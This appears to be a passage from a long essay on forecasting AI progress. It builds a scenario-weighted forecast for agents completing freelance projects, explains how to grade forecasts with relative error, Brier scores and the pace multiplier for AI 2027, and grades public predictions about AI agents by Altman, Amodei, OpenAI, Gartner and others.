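October 2027 looks more precise than it is. The table shows how far the log-odds date moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | 90% reached |
|---|---|
| As above | October 2027 |
| The true July rate was 20% | July 2027 |
| The true July rate was 11% | April 2028 |
| One project in 20 can never pass | January 2028 |
| Progress returns to its pace from October 2025 to February 2026 | December 2028 |
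| Claude Fable 5's result is left out | December 2028 |

The true July rate could have been 11% or 20%, given chance alone. The last two rows matter more. Part of the rise probably came from improvements to the evaluators' set-up, which they can't make again. Including a single model, which had three times the budget of the others, also brings the forecast date forward by more than a year. The early pace is weak evidence too, because it is based on an increase from six successful projects to ten.

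Reaching 90% may also be very hard. The judges compare each result with work that a professional had already sold, and a second professional might not match it nine times in ten. The Center for AI Safety lists some quick jobs that agents still can't do, such as transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game. Even Fable 5's better work had flaws that a client would notice. Its redesigned engagement ring looked convincing at first glance, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.

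None of the open forecasts covers this question. The experts' date for AGI is a poor substitute, since a system could do these projects and still fall far short of AGI. Epoch's Anson Ho has made a more relevant forecast. In an earlier trial, AI failed every task he gave it from his own job, and he expected this to change by the end of the decade. That is one person's view of one job, but it suggests keeping a substantial share of the probability after 2028.

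A forecaster can combine this evidence by describing a few scenarios, giving each a weight, and taking the weighted average of the probabilities estimated under each. The weights and probabilities below are judgements.

| Course of events | Weight | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds keep doubling about every three months | 35% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| The pace halves because the gains from the new set-up don't recur | 40% | 5% | 35% | 75% |
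| A stubborn group of projects keeps the rate below 90% for years | 25% | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| **Weighted average** | | **16%** | **43%** | **70%** |

The first row has only a 40% chance for 2027, even though the log-odds line reaches 90% that October, because the evaluators also need time to test the agent and publish the result. Rounded to the nearest five points, the forecast is a 15% chance by the end of 2027, 45% by the end of 2028 and 70% by the end of 2030. The median is around the middle of 2029, almost two years later than the date from the log-odds line alone.

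### Evidence that would change the forecast

The next score matters most. For the best agent available in December 2026, the first scenario implies a rate of about 39% and the second about 27%. Chance could move either figure by about six percentage points, so one good test would distinguish the two scenarios fairly well.

To update, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the chance of that score under that course of events, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose a score of 38% or more has a 50% chance under the first course, 10% under the second and 5% under the third. Such a score would raise the first course's weight from 35% to 77%. The table is based on assumed chances of 2%, 15% and 50%, in the same order, for a score of 20% or less.

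| Next score | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new score | 16% | 43% | 70% |
| 38% or more | 32% | 68% | 88% |
| 20% or less | 3% | 17% | 43% |

Other evidence could come sooner or cost less. If Claude Opus 4.6 were rerun in the new set-up, a score near 4% would mean that the models themselves had improved, which would support the faster course, while a score of 10% would make the slower course look more likely. Having a second group of professionals do some of the projects would show whether anyone can realistically reach 90%. If new agents began to pass the music and animation projects that every earlier agent had failed, the third course should get much less than a quarter of the weight.

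## Grading numerical forecasts against results

The freelance forecast can't be graded before the end of 2027, but many older forecasts can already be graded. Grading them requires knowing how much the score was expected to change, as well as the difference between the forecast and the result. In a survey for 2025, for example, the median forecast for one programming benchmark was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. A forecast that misses by seven points is good if the score was expected to change by fifty points, but poor if the expected change was ten.

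### Error against a simple baseline

In a survey AI Digest ran around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

One way to grade such forecasts is to compare them with a baseline that takes no skill, such as assuming that nothing will change:

relative error = |forecast − result| ÷ |starting value − result|

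Relative error is a forecast's error divided by the error from assuming no change. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one no better than assuming no change scores 1. On OSWorld, the test of ordinary computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%, so the forecast was off by 12.6 points. A forecast that the score would stay at 24.5% would have been off by 48.1 points, so the relative error is 12.6/48.1, or 0.26.

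| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.02 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.27 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.56 |
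| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 7.9 |

The last column lets readers compare a miss in dollars with a miss in percentage points. By that measure, the forecast about public concern was easily the worst, even though it was wrong by less than 1.5 percentage points. A forecast of no change would have been almost eight times as accurate.

The grade for SWE-bench Verified depends on the starting score. The survey first gave 55%, but then OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 71.7%. With a starting score of 55%, forecasters expected a rise of 33 points and the actual rise was 26, a respectable result with a relative error of 0.27. With a starting score of 71.7%, they expected 16 points and the actual rise was 9, a relative error of 0.77. The first grade is fair for people who answered before the announcement, and the second for those who answered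 after it. The published median mixes the two groups, so neither grade is quite right for it.

Combining forecasts made before and after o3 also makes the FrontierMath forecasters look more accurate than they were. The median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median after o3 was about 10% too high. The combined median of 40% nearly matched the result, partly because these errors cancelled out.

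Assuming no change is also a very easy baseline to beat when everybody knows that a quantity is growing. Extending the recent trend is a tougher baseline. Many respondents thought that revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling the survey's $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, so the median of $16 billion was only a little better than the trend. The $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, and tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the result than the survey's median. Much of that gap comes from an error in the inputs, which forecasters can fix by checking the date of every starting figure.

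### Why the survey missed in both directions

Even with the newer starting figure, forecasters would have been far too low on revenue, because it grew about 4.8-fold in a year. Epoch AI concludes that most people probably read the question correctly and didn't expect such fast growth. Some of the error could come from people who forecast total revenue for 2025, which would be lower than the annualised revenue the question asked about (the current rate scaled up to a year). But of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full-year total.

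On Cybench, respondents' explanations suggest two other causes. Some didn't extend the existing trend and argued instead that the benchmark was hard, which is a reason to expect a low score today but little help in predicting next year's. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking contests attracts scrutiny, but the companies were more willing to publish them than these respondents expected.

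Some people forecast too little progress on OSWorld because they thought it required a good understanding of images, which language models are weak at. But an agent can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen, by typing commands or editing files directly. Forecasters often judge how hard a task will be for an AI by picturing it working the way a person does, so their forecasts are too low when there is an easier method.

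The forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was too high, although each reason for it was sensible. Companies were training hard for the benchmark, its tasks suited the new reasoning models, and benchmark scores often rise quickly once they get past the middle. But the forecast left little room for tasks that no agent can pass. If 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty, which was the usual estimate when Epoch wrote its analysis, an agent has to pass between 93% and 98% of the sound ones to score 88%. If more than 12% are faulty, no agent can legitimately score 88%. The many models Epoch had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems. Some forecasts for RE-Bench exceeded its theoretical maximum of about 1.82.

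Forecasters can therefore guess too low when they don't extend a trend, and too high when they extend it even though the measure is near its ceiling. Neither revenue nor METR's time horizon is near a ceiling, so the main risk in forecasting them is assuming the trend will end sooner than it does.

### Checking the ranges

About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If people judge their own uncertainty well, about four in five of those intervals should contain the result.

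| Question | Intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

Across all seven questions the share is about 77%, which is close to the ideal. This is weaker evidence than 906 separate tests would be, because all the intervals for a given question were tested against the same result. The 906 intervals therefore amount to only seven tests, and a surprise in one of them, such as the revenue, makes many people wrong at once.

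The SWE-bench row also shows why a median forecast needs a range. The median was seven points too high, but most people who gave a range included the actual score of 81%, which matters more than the median's error to anyone planning around the forecast.

### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score grades probability forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. Always saying 50% scores 0.25.

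The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. OpenAI raised its ratings in all three areas that could be graded.

| Would OpenAI raise its risk rating for... | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium? | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from medium to high? | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
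| Model autonomy, from low to medium? | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50% would earn. The 30% forecast accounts for most of the error. Epoch AI found that many people doubted a model could give much help to someone with only basic training in biology, and they again underestimated what models could do.

This average is nowhere near enough to show that the survey was no better than a coin. If the 30% had been 32%, the average would have been just below 0.25 and the survey would have done better than a coin. The survey also asked a fourth question, about persuasion, and the median answer was 40%. Nobody could grade it because OpenAI removed that category from its framework. A "no" would have lowered the average to 0.23, and a "yes" would have raised it to 0.28.

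With only three questions, luck greatly affects the score. Even if the three probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, the forecaster would score 0.26 or worse about 40% of the time. The events weren't independent, since one company made all three decisions about the same models.

Someone who always says 70% and is right 70% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. That difference is small relative to the variation from one question to the next, so by a rough calculation it takes about 80 independent questions to distinguish the two with reasonable confidence. Very few people have made 80 gradable forecasts about AI agents. Brier scores are therefore most useful for large question sets, or for comparing two forecasters who answered the same questions.

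### The pace multiplier

*AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025, describes a whole course of events, so grading it only by hits and misses would lose a lot of information. A prediction that came true two months late would count the same as one that never came true. The forecasters therefore use a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

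The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. Here are some of the parts:

- *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, from a starting point of 72%. The best score that the AI Futures Project counts was 74.5%, for Claude Opus 4.1.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
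- A leading company was supposed to be worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so a step that should have taken about two months took six.
- The AI Futures Project rated the speed-up of AI research as behind schedule, mostly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

The overall grade depends on how these results are combined. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project instead grouped the predictions into categories and combined the categories, which gives between 58% and 66%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it argues that the main uncertainty about AI timelines is what a given amount of computing power can achieve, so the amount itself shouldn't determine almost half of the grade.

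That is a good argument for grouping, though it would be more convincing if the weights had been published before the results came in. The choice affects the projected dates. *AI 2027* has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 84%, between about May 2027 and July 2028. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the AI Futures Project estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. Every version of the average is below 1, however, so the finding that 2025 went more slowly than the scenario doesn't depend on the weights.

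The result for coding time horizons is harder to interpret because an error in the chart published with *AI 2027* left two multipliers. Progress in 2025 was 0.66 times as fast as the published line, but 1.04 times as fast as a central line from the model that the chart was supposed to show. Readers could only see the published line, so 0.66 is the right grade for the forecast they were given. The 1.04 figure is more useful for deciding whether the model deserves any trust. The AI Futures Project reports both, despite the obvious temptation to report only the better number.

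A more basic objection to the method is that a ratio of speeds makes sense only if equal steps on the scale mean equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has this property, unlike temperature, where each extra degree is the same amount of heat. For example, if a time horizon is predicted to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.5 but reaches 8, progress was 3.3 times as fast as predicted when counted in hours and twice as fast when counted in doublings.

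Measuring how late a milestone is partly avoids this problem, because it requires only that a higher score is better. *AI 2027* forecast that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% in about five months. After nearly nine months, at the end of 2025, the best score in the survey's records was 80.9%. Progress toward that milestone was therefore less than 0.55 times as fast as forecast.

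### Why readers gave the same forecast different grades

Others have also graded *AI 2027* and reached very different conclusions from much the same evidence. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) checked the forecast's two benchmark predictions in mid-July 2025. The best score on OSWorld was 45.2%, against a predicted 65%, and the best on SWE-bench Verified was 75%, against a predicted 85%. The post suggested that events might be moving at half the predicted speed, which would delay a self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029.

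In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that the predictions were late "by weeks, not months". By then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62% on a version of OSWorld and 82% on SWE-bench Verified. A few days later, an agent built on GPT-5 reached 70% on OSWorld.

Some of the disagreement is about the deadline. "Mid-2025" could mean the end of June or the middle of July, but one of the scenario's writers replied to the July post that it meant the end of August, and accepted that they had never made this clear. By mid-July, about two thirds of the time to the end of August had passed. Assuming steady progress was expected, SWE-bench Verified scores were then rising at about 70% of the predicted pace and OSWorld scores at about 40%. If the deadline was mid-July, the scores had risen by only 50% and 26% of the predicted amounts.

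Grading a short forecast as "weeks late" is also misleading, because a month's delay on a five-month prediction is a large relative error. In the discussion of the October post, its writer accepted that progress might be about 25% slower than predicted, which would move the scenario's dramatic events from January 2027 to June 2027. A critic in the same discussion thought a slowdown of one third was the most generous estimate and that the evidence pointed to 2029 or later.

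Much of that argument was about which scores to count. Anthropic had published some results in which the model made several attempts at each problem and a scoring model chose the best. These scores are several points higher than single-attempt results. The table shows how much of the predicted rise on SWE-bench Verified had happened by the end of August 2025, depending on which scores are counted.

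| Starting score | Score reached | Share of the predicted rise |
|---|---|---|
| 72%, the AI Futures Project's figure | 74.5% | 19% |
| 65%, the best on the public leaderboard | 74.5% | 48% |
| 70.3%, with several attempts | 80.2%, with several attempts | 67% |

The last row is the most favourable, but it is consistent because both the starting score and the result allow several attempts. Comparing a single-attempt starting score with a several-attempt result would count the change of method as progress. For delegated work, single attempts are usually the better measure, for the same reasons as with a restaurant booking. The main fault is that *AI 2027* gave a target without specifying the starting score or the scoring method.

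### When the test changes after the forecast

The October post first compared a prediction about OSWorld with scores on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version. A reader pointed this out, and the writer added a correction but argued that the two were similar enough to compare. Some models do better on the repaired version and others do worse:

| Model | OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | 36% |
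| OpenAI's Operator | 38% | 31% |

The writer took this as a sign that neither version is clearly harder, and skilled people score around 70% on both. That may be true on average, but individual scores moved by seven or eight points. The post treats the three-point gap between 62% and 65% as a near miss, but comparing scores across versions is too rough to support that.

A benchmark can also change without getting a new name. Epoch AI quotes Greg Burnham's warning that a major update in July 2025 changed most of OSWorld's tasks, that 10% of the instructions changed again later, and that another 10% of tasks rely on live websites. A site redesign can make such a task impossible. Even identical scores can mislead. The survey's 72.6% for the end of 2025 matches GPT-6 Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0 in 2026, but the tasks are different, so the match doesn't mean that agents didn't improve over the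 year.

Results can also change, as when Epoch corrected its OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the survey's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. On FrontierMath, the starting score of about 25% came from OpenAI's own test of o3, but the final result came from Epoch, whose tests had given o3 at most 18.7%. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which might have scored higher.

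METR also revises its time horizon estimates after publishing them, which can change a forecast's grade. When it introduced new tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its series. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose in January and fell again in March, so a forecast that some model would reach three hours by August 2025 would have been graded false, then true, then too close to call. It is best to keep the old grade and print the new one beside it, with the reason for the change.

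### Scenarios and self-grading

People who grade their own forecasts make many small decisions, and they can be lenient in each one. A public tracker of *AI 2027* reported 100% accuracy in its early months. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* found that the predictions the tracker had marked as correct were obvious, very general or already true when the scenario came out. Only two predictions in that chapter of the scenario were numerical, and both were behind schedule in July.

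The AI Futures Project graded itself more harshly. It reported, for instance, that the leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the scenario had put the leader three to nine months ahead. Its numerical grade is also lower than the one an admirer gave in October. Verbal predictions are easier to grade generously, because people who agree about the facts can still interpret a word differently. The project counted the claim that companies "frequently" update their models as roughly right, but one reader had taken it to mean daily or weekly retraining and gave it a B or B minus.

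*AI 2027* presents a scenario that its writers have said was faster than their median forecasts, which by July 2025 ranged from roughly 2028 to 2033. Its timeline was closer to the year most of them considered most likely. The 65% therefore measures how reality compared with one fast scenario, and doesn't show that the writers themselves were 35% too optimistic.

A scenario that assumes the most likely duration for every step tends to predict completion too early, because a delay can add far more time than good luck can save. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 75% chance of taking two months and a 25% chance of taking six. Such a scenario would predict completion in 20 months. But the steps take three months on average, so the expected total is 30 months, and the chance that all ten take only two months each is under 6%.

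The pace multiplier is the right tool for checking whether the world is following the fast scenario in *AI 2027*. Grading what its writers believed would require comparing events with the probabilities they gave for each year. Much of the disagreement over *AI 2027* comes from answering one of these questions with evidence about the other.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

By early December 2026, several forecasts for the end of the year can be graded, at least provisionally. The clearest are about METR's 80% time horizon and include the three medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey. On a fast trajectory similar to that of *AI 2027*, the horizon was projected to reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year.

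The working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, roughly equivalent to an 80% horizon of eight hours.

| Forecast | Predicted 80% horizon | Error against 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 1.4 doublings too low |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 1.2 doublings too low |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 1.2 doublings too low |
| *AI 2027*-speed trajectory | 120 hours | 3.9 doublings too high |

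It is fairly certain that the forecasts were too low, but not by how much, because the conversion is so rough. If Astra's 80% horizon is at the bottom of its plausible range, just under four hours, the superforecasters were almost exactly right. The public's forecast was too low even then, because Claude Mythos Preview had already passed it in May. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives that model a horizon of four hours, which would put it above all three median forecasts.

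Errors in METR's human timings don't excuse the panels' forecasts, because the panels were predicting what METR would measure. Dividing eight hours by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 happens to give about 3.5 hours, but correcting an error that affects every model equally would also lower the 1.5 hours that the panels started from.

A simple trend would have been more accurate than the panels' forecasts. The table extrapolates from 1.5 hours in late April to the end of December, using each of METR's three doubling times from January.

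| Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 3.7 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 5.8 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 10.9 hours |

All three groups gave a median below even the slowest of these. They evidently expected progress to slow within months, though the data they had showed no sign of that. This is the same mistake as in the Cybench forecasts, although these groups had much better forecasting records.

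The *AI 2027* trajectory erred in the other direction because it assumed a sharp acceleration. To get from Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes in November 2025 to 120 hours by the end of 2026, the time horizon would have had to double eight times, or once every seven weeks. METR's reported doubling time is about twice as long. The trajectory had looked slightly too slow at the end of 2025, with its multiplier of 1.04, but the steep part was still to come. Accuracy in the early part of a scenario is weak evidence for the accuracy of a later part that relies on a different mechanism.

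*METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January update, instead predicted that growth in time horizons would probably slow down in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. It estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure reported in November. The slowdown hasn't appeared so far, but the forecast still has a year to come true.

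METR's own staff were also too cautious, if the 50% horizon of a working week reported in November holds up. They gave a 68% chance to a horizon above 16 hours, which would have a Brier score of 0.10, and a 29% chance to one above 32 hours, which would have a score of 0.50. The average of 0.30 is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to both questions. But this is even weaker evidence than the survey's three questions, because a model can't pass 32 hours without passing 16.

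Forecasts of AI speeding up its own development are harder to grade. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project rated this as behind schedule. Then METR's investigation at Anthropic found a 1.9-times speed-up on the company's own index, which Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, called several months ahead of the scenario.

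The numbers match partly by coincidence, because they measure different things. The scenario compares research with and without AI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 with how fast they improved from March 2024 to October 2025, as Infobae explains. Counting only the part of the increase that METR attributes to AI would reduce 1.9 to about 1.7. But some of the models' improvement comes from more computing power, so research alone may have sped up more than overall improvement did. METR's range also includes outcomes well behind the scenario and well ahead of it. For these reasons, the grade can't be much more precise than "roughly on schedule at one company."

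Ryan Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low. According to Zvi, he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the top of his range is the bottom of METR's. Outsiders were at a disadvantage because the released models alone could support the view that progress had continued at its old rate, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. A forecaster who works from public results is always a few months behind, and at the current doubling time that lag can amount to a whole doubling.

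## Judging public predictions about agents at work

Forecasts of benchmark scores can at least be checked against the actual scores. When Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year, he didn't specify a task, a success rate or who would judge the result, and people still disagree about whether he was right. Predictions like his are still worth grading because companies act on them. Meta reorganised its staff in 2026 partly because its executives expected agents to improve quickly.

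### Two readings of the same words

A prediction without resolution criteria can still get a fair grade in four steps:

1. Find the original words and their date.
2. Write down two meanings that a reasonable listener could have given them at the time. The strict reading is the hardest for the forecaster to satisfy, and the generous reading is the easiest.
3. Decide what evidence would settle each reading.
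4. Grade both.

The vague wording matters only if the two grades differ. In that case, the prediction's critics and defenders may agree on all the facts and disagree only about what the words meant.

The grader should do step 3 before looking at the results but usually knows them already, so it helps to ask someone who hasn't followed the story to write the two readings. Even the generous reading must be able to turn out false, so both readings have to ignore the "may" in Altman's "we may see".

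People often skip step 1, and predictions tend to get bolder as others repeat them. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* quotes Altman's "may" in full, but its opening line says he predicted that agents "will" join the workforce. *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?* (Kell, 2025), published that December, drops the "may" altogether and reports Altman as saying that agents "would finally" do so.

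The examples in a prediction can also change when people repeat it. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, spoke about agents in Davos on 21 January 2025. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, gives Weil's examples as paperwork and hotel rooms, but the interview he cites, Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), gives them as forms and restaurant reservations. This mistake is harmless, but a grader who tested agents on hotel bookings would be testing the wrong task.

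### Altman and Weil on 2025

Altman said the first AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". A strict reading requires agents to do employees' work in a range of jobs and measurably change companies' output. A generous reading requires only that at least one kind of agent do a substantial share of the ordinary work at some companies.

Read strictly, the prediction failed. Kell cites a Deloitte survey in which 30% of organisations were exploring agents but only 11% actively used them in production. Newport argues that AI companies expected agents' skill at programming to carry over to other work, and that it didn't. In his example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport is a critic and chose this example himself, so it doesn't show how often agents failed, but the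 survey supports his broader point.

The generous reading came true, mostly because of coding agents. Newport describes these as an achievement of earlier years, but Anthropic released Claude Code only in February 2025, after Altman's post. Ryan Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that by October AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into their shared code base. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said he had written no code himself for more than two months, so he must have stopped by late November (Nolan 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

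Use had also spread well beyond AI companies. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Some agents also worked outside programming. Capital One told Kell that its agent for car dealers was 55% more successful at turning enquiries into sales.

It is less clear whether any of this changed companies' *output* in 2025. In METR's trial that year, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. But it is reasonable to count an agent as part of the workforce when it writes half of a company's new code.

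Weil's prediction was more specific. He said that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", and he said of chores such as forms and reservations, "We're going to be able to do that, no question." On a strict reading, he predicted that ordinary users would be able to depend on ChatGPT for such chores by the end of that year. That did not happen, and even in October 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its newest agent was less effective at booking tickets.

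On the generous reading, Weil's prediction required only that ChatGPT or a related product manage such chores sometimes. That came true two days after he spoke, when OpenAI released a preview of its first agent, Operator, which could order groceries and buy concert tickets on the web. Axios' *AI+* (2025) described it as only a slightly easier way to do both. Weil deserves little credit for foresight here, since he was describing a product his own company was about to launch.

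### Amodei on AI-written code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his prediction on 10 March 2025. The transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), contains three claims that people often run together:

- He thought that within three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code.
- He said that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it.
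- He expected programmers still to specify what the software should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure.

"The code" could mean all professional code or just Anthropic's. Amodei was answering a question about jobs, which suggests he meant the whole industry, but he introduced the figure with "what we are finding", which suggests he meant his own company. The prediction therefore covers the industry on a strict reading and only Anthropic on a generous one.

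The 90% prediction was wrong on both readings. Greenblatt's estimate of about half is for a little over seven months after the prediction, when the deadline had already passed. He thought only a minority of teams at Anthropic had reached 90%. Including scripts that people run once and throw away would bring the figure closer to 90%, but few listeners would have understood the prediction that way.

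There is less evidence for the industry as a whole. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true figure would have to be about four times as high for the prediction to be right.

Amodei defended his March prediction in September by saying that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when pressed he added that this applied to many teams and not uniformly. That qualification introduced a third interpretation of the prediction, which nobody could have guessed in March.

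Greenblatt suggests that if Amodei's median was four and a half months, the middle of his range, Amodei was giving about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. Because that didn't happen, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have earned but far from the worst possible score of 1. Greenblatt expected AI to reach 90% at Anthropic 9 to 15 months after the prediction.

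The twelve-month claim is harder to grade. It was true of Cherny by January 2026, but one engineer who runs a coding product doesn't represent his whole company, let alone the industry. The third claim was right, because people still decide what AI-written software should do.

Greenblatt also says that 90% would be less impressive than it sounds. AI makes it easy to write a lot of low-value code, so he guesses that engineers who reached 90% would be less than twice as productive. Even if Amodei had been right, his figure would have been a poor measure of how much work agents could take over.

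### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and warned that the effort might fail completely. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the goal met "according to our measurements". A company's goal differs slightly from a forecast, because the company can work toward it and decides when to stop.

A company can also refine the definition of its goal before judging whether it has met it. Before the deadline, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told The Decoder that people could delegate tasks to the intern that would take a person a few days. In September OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including tasks of that length. Both qualifiers make the goal easier to meet. Altman had also originally said the intern would run on hundreds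 of thousands of specialised chips, which OpenAI left out of its definition.

On the strict reading, which follows Pachocki, people hand over tasks lasting several days and the system usually completes them. OpenAI's own data suggest that this hasn't happened. In October its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, and the strict reading requires a much higher rate on longer tasks.

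On the generous reading, the system needs to complete some tasks of that length while a person steers it. OpenAI's staff gave agents steadily harder work during 2026, so the system probably meets this standard. The standard is also close to what people expect of a human intern, who wouldn't usually be left alone for a week. But neither definition includes a success rate, so an outsider can't check the verdict even with full access to OpenAI's records.

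### Gartner on cancelled projects

In June 2025 the research company Gartner (2025) predicted that organisations would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. The prediction has a threshold and a deadline, but grading it would also require someone to count the projects and the cancellations.

Gartner's prediction that more than 40% of agent projects will be cancelled is hard to judge because it isn't clear which projects count. Gartner complained of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel chatbots and older automation software as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors were genuine. Including the relabelled products could change the cancellation rate a lot. On a strict reading, the prediction comes true only if more than 40% of all genuine agent projects are cancelled for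 the reasons Gartner gave. On a generous reading, it comes true if a large survey finds that companies have dropped more than 40% of whatever they call agent projects.

Both predictions have a year left to run, and their grades are still undecided. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 IT managers and found that 20% of their AI projects had failed outright and 28% had fully succeeded. Those figures cover all kinds of AI, not just agents, and many of the remaining projects could still succeed or fail.

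A survey by Sinch, which sells communications software, found that 74% of large companies had rolled back an AI agent, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. The figure counts companies instead of projects, so it supports Gartner's prediction less strongly than it may seem to. If every company had ten projects, each with a 13% chance of being rolled back, about 75% of companies would have rolled back at least one. A company might also relaunch an agent after fixing it, and 62% of the companies surveyed had agents in production.

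Even if the forecast clearly came true, the cancellations would be weak evidence that agents don't work. Gartner's analyst described most of the projects as early experiments, and a company that runs five cheap trials to find two good uses will cancel the other three.

Gartner's optimistic forecasts are no easier to interpret. The June announcement also predicted that 33% of business applications would include agents by 2028. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted 40% by the end of 2026. The second forecast was about "task-specific" agents, so the definition may have changed. If it didn't, Gartner brought its forecast forward by at least a year.

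### Zuckerberg's disappointment

On 2 July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's employees that agent development "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months. Paul and Rozen, in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, reported this from a recording. Executives had formed that expectation in January and February, when they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code and worried that Meta would adapt too slowly. In May the company laid off about 10% of its staff and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams.

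Nobody outside Meta has seen the original forecast, so the only available assessment of it is Zuckerberg's own. His assessment is fairly credible because he was admitting a mistake to people whose colleagues had lost their jobs.

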